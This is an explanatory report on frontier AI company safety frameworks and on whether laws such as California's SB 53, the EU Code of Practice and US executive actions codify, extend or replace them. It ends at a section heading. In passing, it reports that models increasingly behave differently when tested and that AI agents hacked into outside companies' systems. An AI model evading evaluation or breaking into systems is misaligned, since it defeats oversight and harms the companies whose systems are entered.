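# Company AI safety frameworks and government safety mandates: whether law codifies, extends or replaces them

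## What company safety frameworks are, and three things a law can do to them

A company safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, began publishing these documents in 2023, when no law required them to. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that refer to such documents, so a frontier developer may now also need a statutory framework, which is a safety document required by law. The statutory framework can be the same text as the company's own or a different one.

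Whether these rules hold companies to what they had already promised, add to those promises, or replace them depends partly on what the companies wrote.

### What is in a framework

The basic unit of a company safety framework is a conditional promise, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "if-then commitment". The report gives an example in which, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the developer will strengthen security, control how it deploys the model and monitor use in real time. Everything else in a framework exists to make these promises workable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that works on frontier model safety, compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025.

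A framework has to list the risks it covers, and a risk it omits triggers no action under it. Most developers include CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously or automate AI research. They choose these risks using threat models, which are plausible accounts of how a model could lead to a catastrophe. The lists differ somewhat. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend), NVIDIA covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere covers child sexual exploitation and insecure code.

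For each risk, the developer then sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stated safeguards. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human. These thresholds are qualitative, so someone has to judge how much help counts as "meaningful". xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which are easier to check, but a score on a public test may be only loosely related to the real danger. Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks typically lack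 the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

Developers run evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe the usual kinds: question-and-answer tests of dangerous knowledge, long tasks that the model carries out step by step as an agent, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do with the model's help. A test that doesn't draw out a model's full abilities makes the model look safer than it is, so seven of the twelve developers in METR's comparison say they will try to draw them out. Nine say when or how often they will test.

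Test results are often inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger protections on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. None of the three companies had shown that its model could provide such help. Testing has since become harder, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each.

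A threshold triggers two main kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Deployment measures, such as filters, monitoring and restricted access, limit what users can get out of the model. The developer may also have promised to stop if neither is good enough. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

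Companies can attach quite different responses to the same risk label, which matters once a law holds each company to its own framework. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI could release a model rated High if it had adequate safeguards, Microsoft required further review and mitigations at High, and Meta's entry for High was "do not release". The three companies also defined High differently, so the label alone isn't enough to rank them.

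So far, companies themselves have usually decided whether a threshold has been crossed and whether the safeguards suffice. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. NVIDIA scores its models from one to five and requires higher-level approval for higher scores. A business unit leader must approve a model scored four, and an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, must approve one scored five. Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could report suspected breaches anonymously. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. All of these people and bodies get their authority from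 rules that the company wrote. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's review of the leading developers, found that their frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority.

Finally, the developer can change the text of its framework. All twelve frameworks provide for updates, and Anthropic has used this power most visibly. The version history in METR's *Published company policies* starts with 1.0 in September 2023, followed by 2.0 in October 2024 and two amendments in spring 2025. Version 3.0 came in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anthropic has therefore issued nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026. Some of the changes were minor, but version 3.0 dropped a commitment to pause development if safety measures were inadequate. It is reasonable to let a company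 revise its framework, since the science of testing moves quickly and a threshold that made sense in 2023 may be useless now. But if the company can rewrite its commitments at will, they constrain it only as much as its revision procedure does.

### Where the frameworks came from

In 2023 a number of large technology companies signed voluntary AI principles championed by the White House (Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*). Such voluntary pledges have a mixed record. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier commitments in which AI companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

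Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic developed it with METR, which published a broader proposal for such policies later that month. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, then stated the idea as a general rule that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place. He argued that people who disagree about whether catastrophic risks are close can still agree on what to do if a particular capability appears. He also argued that voluntary adoption could serve as a prototype for later regulation, so putting these frameworks into law was part of the case for them from early on.

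What turned one company's policy into something like an industry norm was a summit. On 21 May 2024, as the AI Seoul Summit opened, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Zhipu AI from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, the promises take up eight numbered paragraphs. Each company undertook to:

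- assess the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, including before deployment;
- set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", and explain how it chose them;
- say what it would do when a model met or exceeded a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model at all;
- assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry this out;
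- report publicly on how it was doing, except where that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A company could change its approach later if it announced the change publicly and gave reasons.

The commitments let each company set its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", and contain no penalty for a company that does nothing. In the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), xAI's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks said the commitments would help lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation, and Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

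Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. A published framework was the only deliverable with a deadline. Twelve signatories have published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The other eight missed that deliverable. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, shows that six have published no framework (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) and two have published something narrower (IBM and Samsung).

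The number of companies that have adopted frameworks still seems to be twelve. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a research organisation's commentary on the 2026 revision, gives the same count, Anthropic and eleven followers. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026, however, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

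### Codifying, extending and displacing

Larkfield, a fictional frontier developer, has a safety framework containing the sentence "if a model reaches High cyber capability, apply safeguards X before release". The framework defines High elsewhere, and X stands for a stated package of measures, perhaps filters that block requests for attack code, plus monitoring of suspicious accounts. Larkfield's newest model has just done very well on the hacking tests, and the launch is three weeks away.

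Under a voluntary regime, Larkfield can keep, break or rewrite the promise, and it answers for that choice mainly to its customers, staff and the press.

A law codifies a framework when it requires the developer to write its own framework and follow it. Larkfield would then break the law if it released the model without X, but it would still have decided what High means and what X contains.

A law extends a framework when it keeps the developer's document but subjects its content or execution to outside standards, regulators or auditors. Somebody outside Larkfield could then find that the company had set the High threshold beyond the reach of any model, or that X was missing on the day of release.

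A law displaces a framework when government sets the thresholds, chooses the safeguards or makes the release decisions itself. An agency would specify the level of cyber capability and the safeguards required at that level, or would decide whether Larkfield could release the model at all, and Larkfield's own sentence would have no legal force on the point.

A law can list the topics a framework must address and still only codify it, because a company like Larkfield must then write about thresholds but still decides where to set them. California's SB 53 works this way. The EU's Code of Practice extends frameworks because it sets an outside standard for their content. It calls for risk tiers that are measurable and include at least one the model has not yet reached. If a regulator can reject Larkfield's drafts until one contains the threshold the regulator had in mind, the regulator has in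 effect replaced the framework. As a rough test, the law has not replaced the framework if Larkfield could have complied by writing something materially different.

Codifying a framework also carries its flaws into law. Larkfield's sentence is clearer than much of what real companies have published. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed all twelve companies' frameworks, found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had complied. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by any of its peers would score 54% on the assessment's scale, triple the current median of about 18%. If Larkfield had promised "appropriate safeguards" instead of X, a court or regulator would have very little to enforce.

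People who say that a law "replaces" company frameworks may mean that the legal duty takes the place of a company's framework rather than existing alongside it, or that the government rather than the company decides the content. They often confuse these two claims.

Whether a company keeps its framework document is a separate question from who decides the content. Larkfield might file a short statutory framework with the state and go on publishing its longer voluntary policy, in which case the legal duty exists alongside the company's framework and Larkfield has written both documents. Or it might retire the voluntary policy and keep only the statutory document, with the same sentence about High cyber capability carried over word for word. It would then be true that the law had replaced the old framework, even though no official had decided anything about cyber risk. A government might instead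 set the cyber threshold and the safeguards by regulation while Larkfield keeps its own framework for biological risks, and perhaps a stricter cyber rule than the regulation demands. Larkfield's document would survive, but the government would have taken over the decision that the law addresses. The terms codify, extend and displace describe what the law does to a framework's content, regardless of how many documents the company has.

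Different parts of the same statute can also fall into different categories. SB 53 lets developers set their own capability thresholds, but it gives them 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company cannot extend that deadline in its framework.

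## The case for leaving company frameworks voluntary

A government can also leave company frameworks voluntary. Larkfield could then revise its promise about High cyber capability as it learned more. Officials would work with the company by agreement, and it could be sued, like any other business, if its products hurt someone.

The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of this approach. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the president wrote that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The vice president said in September that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The companies have supported the approach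 less consistently. OpenAI called the June order an important step, but its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also said in a statement that Fortune (2026) published that safety frameworks should develop through "democratic institutions", which is not an argument for leaving them to the companies.

### The arguments for holding back

The science of AI safety is immature, and a law written today would have to rely on it. The bioweapon tests of 2025 showed that a developer can test a model at length and still not know whether it has crossed a threshold. If a legislature picked one test now, every developer would have to use it, including any that had found a better one. Companies with voluntary frameworks can try different methods. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is mostly critical of voluntary measures but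 grants this advantage and two more. A company can follow one approach in every country where it operates, and it can write its policy for purposes other than limiting legal risk. A safety team writing for its own engineers can set ambitious goals that a lawyer might strike from a binding document.

Experiments only help if companies copy the ones that work, and the low scores in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggest that they often don't. Most companies had not adopted the leading practices, even though these were already in published documents.

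Developers also know far more about their models than anyone else does, because they see the training runs, the failed tests and the behaviour that never reaches the public. An agency would have to get many of its facts from the companies it regulated. This is a good reason to let developers write their own frameworks, but a much weaker reason to let them ignore what they wrote. Outsiders may want an auditor because they know less than the company does.

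Rules also go out of date. When seven companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, the text covered models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2. The White House used a different definition when eight more companies signed that September. Officials could change the text within two months because it wasn't law, whereas changing a statute takes a vote of the legislature. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked in the Trump administration, objects to fixed rules more broadly. In *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that government prescriptions for mitigating frontier risks are "likely to cause more problems than they solve".

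Developers are still subject to general law when their safety frameworks are voluntary. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs, already requires them to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to others. BSA (2025), a software trade group, says these duties are "not static rules" and change with technology and social expectations, so a court can judge a developer by current standards of care. Ball points out that AI companies are more exposed to tort liability than internet companies have been, because Section 230, a federal statute, shields websites from much liability for what their users post. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already applies consumer protection law to companies' claims about AI, including safety claims, according to the National Law Review. Plaintiffs have begun to sue AI developers under such laws.

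Courts mostly act after the harm, though. A negligence suit works fairly well when a faulty product injures a few people, because the company can pay and its competitors take notice. It would do little about an engineered pandemic, where the damage could exceed everything the company owns and many of the victims would be dead. Developers acknowledge risks on this scale. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus contained a warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

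Most of these arguments count against replacing company frameworks, but only weakly against codifying them. If the law only required Larkfield to keep its own cyber promise, Larkfield would still choose the test, use its own knowledge and update the threshold when it became outdated. A supporter of voluntary frameworks who opposes even that requirement has to argue either that companies would promise less if their promises were legally binding, or that they already keep their voluntary promises well enough.

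### Testing by agreement

The federal government has taken an active role. Its main technical instrument is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate their models before release for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces this testing to the Biden administration. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, that let government staff test their models directly. *New AI Executive Order*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the testing agreements as recently expanded.

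Such an agreement gives a company a second opinion from people who may have access to security expertise it lacks, and gives the government an early look at upcoming models. But a company can decline to sign, and a worrying result doesn't by itself stop a release. Larkfield could learn from CAISI that its model had reached High and still launch on schedule.

The June executive order added a second channel, for cyber capabilities. In early May, previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about how quickly attackers might exploit software flaws, and the administration was reportedly considering requiring developers to get government clearance before some releases. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of products before they reach the market. The order Trump signed was much milder. According to PPC Land, a May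 draft had proposed a 90-day review window, and after industry pushback the final text cut it to 30 days.

Under the order, federal agencies first develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer whose model may qualify can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners. The 30 days therefore end with the first release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The order also specifies that this section cannot be read to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

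The government has set its own capability threshold, as a law that replaced company frameworks would, but has attached no duty to it. A developer that refuses access to a covered model does not violate the order.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details shortly before officials briefed them. More than a month later, the document was still confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive",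 but the public has little evidence beyond his statement.

The arrangement may also not have been entirely voluntary. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that companies went along with the process during the summer because the government pressured them and they judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. During this period, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. Anthropic's frontier models were offline for nineteen days under an export control order, which was plainly a legal command. De Mooy objects to reviews before release only when they lack published thresholds or timelines, because a company then depends on its relationship with officials. If she is right, keeping frameworks voluntary on paper may give a company less certainty than a published rule would.

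### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. The signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and the chief executives of Google, Nvidia and xAI. Amazon's founder and the leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

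The document is one page long. Each signatory agreed to put in place four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models entering computer systems without permission;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
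- an independent external auditor that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Zuckerberg said the purpose was to give the public and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). For a company like Larkfield, the external auditor would be the biggest change, since its own staff have so far judged whether its safeguards work. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the signatories left open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Larkfield could therefore select an auditor that checks its controls against its own standards and reports the result to its own board.

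The companies have since agreed on some dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that they would form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by the same January date to review compliance. These details come from CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess.

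The accord is voluntary, with no penalties or enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". If a signatory skipped its audit, the other signatories and the White House could complain but would have no further remedy under the text. The accord does include the idea that it may make sense, "over time", to turn its four steps into law, and its supporters disagree about how soon that should happen. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as a start. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it more like a finished settlement and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

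Voluntary coordination also carries an antitrust risk, because the signatories are competitors who agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm commentary, notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination among developers to "pace" AI development. If a government imposed a common standard, the companies would not have to agree on one among themselves.

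### Ball's compromise

Ball shares the administration's dislike of prescriptive rules, but he wants disclosure to be mandatory. His proposed federal law would require developers that spend above a set amount on AI research to publish how they test for and reduce frontier risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a model specification, a document describing how they intend the model to behave, along with any changes they make for children. The common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, would continue to govern liability. For three years, states could not enact AI laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates or mental health.

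The two disclosure duties have different triggers because they suit different companies. Ball's example is Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research and plans to release nothing until it reaches superintelligence. He wants it to explain how it handles frontier risks, but he sees no point in making it publish a specification for a product nobody can use. General state law on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would still apply to AI. The disclosure duties would be permanent, while the pause on state laws would expire.

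This is the closest option to a middle position between voluntary and codified frameworks. Larkfield would have to adopt a framework and publish it, but would still decide what High means and what to do about it. As Ball describes the duty, the company has to tell the public how it evaluates and mitigates the risks, but no official judges whether the answer is good enough. An injured person could use the published text in court to argue that the company had been careless. Ball expects common-law liability for AI to serve well for the next few years, though he concedes that it may need profound changes in the long run.

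The compromise depends heavily on courts being a sufficient backstop, which is most plausible for ordinary harms that lead to lawsuits, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. For catastrophic risks, the public would know what the company had planned to do but would have to hope that it followed the plan.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The best evidence on whether companies keep voluntary promises comes from their 2023 commitments to the White House. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called these "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024.

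Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator it met, judged by evidence it had published itself by the end of 2024. Two authors independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

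The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies averaged highest, at 92.2%, on the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images, but several earned full marks because they made no models that produce either. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, which much of the rest of a safety framework depends on. The average score was 17% (the paper also gives 22.9%, which doesn't fit the individual scores), and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero. The next weakest area was encouraging outsiders to report flaws, at 34.4%. A voluntary system is supposed to work because companies cooperate with the government, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with it, which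 they did through their testing agreements.

Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep its other promises without reporting it and still score badly. The scores therefore don't show that companies broke about half their promises. Keeping quiet about how model weights are protected can also be sensible, since details might help a thief. But the scoring was generous in places. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

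Supporters of voluntary frameworks can fairly add that several signatories, such as Salesforce, are not frontier developers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. The commitments were also vague, and a vague law would have been hard to follow too. The study includes no comparable group of companies under binding rules, so it can't show how much better a mandate would have done.

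Still, the 17% score on weight security is hard to explain away. At least one company met each of the three indicators in that category, so companies could publish something useful without giving away secrets. More than a year after most of the companies had signed, outsiders could not tell whether they had kept one of their most important promises, and nobody was responsible for checking.

### What companies did unprompted in 2026

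Supporters can reply that the study is out of date and that leading developers have since shown restraint without an order from a court or regulator. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release and gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, including large technology companies and banks. It added 150 organisations to the group in June. In September it reported shutting down several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI submitted Astra for a voluntary government review, and Altman said the company would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

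Restricting Mythos meant turning away customers, and admitting that a company's own agents have broken into other businesses is embarrassing and invites lawsuits. These actions are evidence against the view that companies will do nothing unless the law compels them.

But 2026 did not test a purely voluntary system, because California's SB 53 already required developers to report certain incidents and Washington was openly considering stricter controls. Both gave companies good reason to behave well without being ordered to. The hacking incidents also had victims, who could have gone public themselves. A developer that found an equally serious problem inside its own laboratory could more easily have stayed silent, and outsiders would never have learned about it.

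The disclosures also came after the damage. On the day the companies signed the accord, according to Basu, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the people who knew most about the danger worked at the company, as supporters of voluntary frameworks would expect, but couldn't get it to act.

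## The case for making a company's own framework binding

The smallest legal step beyond a voluntary framework is to make the framework binding on the company that wrote it. California did this with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Developers still write their own frameworks, but the state can now sue a large developer for not following its framework.

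The legislature gave its reason in the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. Lawmakers were making an existing practice more uniform, and they borrowed most of its structure.

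### What SB 53 requires

A company is a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The framework duty applies only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In this example, Larkfield is a large frontier developer.

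The act requires the framework to address catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Some companies promise more than this in their frameworks. NVIDIA's commitments on unlawful discrimination, for example, are probably not enforceable under SB 53 even if they are in the same document.

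A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Publication lets outsiders read the promises, and implementation means that there have to be staff and procedures behind them. The words "comply with" turn the promises into legal duties. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

1. using national, international and industry standards;
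2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has crossed them;
3. applying safeguards in response to the results;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. bringing in outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs new disclosures;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
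8. spotting and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running internal governance that makes sure all of this happens;
10. managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The list includes some topics that companies had preferred not to discuss. Developers must now address model weight security, for which Wang and colleagues gave the 2023 signatories an average score of 17%. But a developer only has to describe its approach, so it could address the fifth topic by writing that it rarely or never uses outside parties.

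The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The report must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators took part and what else the developer did to follow the framework. The developer can include this information in the system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model.

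Release reports don't cover models that a developer uses only internally. For these models, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a careless claim isn't exempt just because the company believed it. A company that tested a model properly and reached the wrong answer should be protected, which matters because so many tests are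 inconclusive.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it for breaking their lighter duties.

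### Skipping, dropping or never promising a safeguard

Larkfield's newest model has reached High cyber capability, so its framework calls for safeguards X before the launch in three weeks.

If Larkfield launches without X, it breaks the law by failing to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general doesn't need to show that anyone got hurt. Larkfield's transparency report also has to summarise the steps it took to follow the framework. Larkfield would have to either admit publicly in that report that it launched without X or falsely claim that X was in place, which would be a separate violation.

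Larkfield could instead amend the framework to drop X before the launch, which is lawful if it publishes the new version and a justification in time. SB 53 gives nobody the power to reject a poor justification. "X was not ready and our main competitor launched last week" would be enough, provided it was true. Larkfield would still have to follow any amendment procedure in its own framework, so a promise to get the board's approval for amendments would bind it until it changed that promise too.

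The 30 days also create a loophole, at least on a literal reading. Larkfield could adopt the new text today, launch without X in 21 days and publish the change nine days later, so customers would still see the old promise on launch day. The attorney general could argue that the old promise still applied at launch because a company has to comply with the framework it has published, but the statute isn't clear on this.

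Finally, if Larkfield never promised X, it doesn't violate SB 53 by launching without it, even if every competitor uses X. Its framework must cover thresholds and safeguards, because the act lists them as topics, but Larkfield can choose weaker safeguards or define High so that no current model qualifies. The act leaves other legal duties in place, so people the model harmed could still sue Larkfield for negligence.

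SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company decides how much safety that framework requires. If two companies launch the same model without the same safeguards, only the one whose framework promised those safeguards violates the act.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California nearly adopted a much stronger law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. According to *SB 53* (2025), a hearing analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the earlier bill would have applied to models that took 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and make reasonable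 efforts to install safeguards.

The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under that rule, Larkfield could not have defended itself by pointing out that it had never promised X, because a court could have found it unreasonable to launch without X whatever the framework contained.

Under SB 1047, outside auditors would have checked each developer's compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first penalty could have been $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. The bill would have extended company frameworks by adding auditors and a standard of reasonableness, and its ban on some releases would have come close to replacing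 them.

Newsom vetoed the bill. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone.

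SB 53 does not really answer the first objection. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue test, so it also misses small developers with dangerous models. But a badly drawn threshold matters less under SB 53, which requires the companies it covers to publish documents, than under SB 1047, which might have prevented them from releasing a product.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts what the state should do. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The group recommended public disclosure of developers' safety practices, a system for reporting harmful incidents, whistleblower protections and third-party evaluation.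 It compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it, and argued that policymakers and outside experts should have access to what developers know about their models.

Wiener then rewrote SB 53 around the report, and the bill changed a great deal over its last summer. The Assembly committee's earlier analysis for a July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), shows a more demanding draft. It required developers to describe their practices "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, and to publish their assessments of internal use. The committee proposed adding annual audits from 2030, which would leave time for an auditing industry to grow.

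By September the bill no longer required audits. The assessments of internal use had become confidential summaries, and contractors had lost whistleblower protection. The attorney general could no longer update by regulation which developers the law covered. The maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million.

Other changes made the bill stricter. The July draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final act lowered the number to 50. More importantly, the July draft required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols, and the legislature later added the words "comply with". This made a company's own text explicitly binding in the same summer that the legislature removed most of the outside checks.

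### What supporters expect from a binding promise

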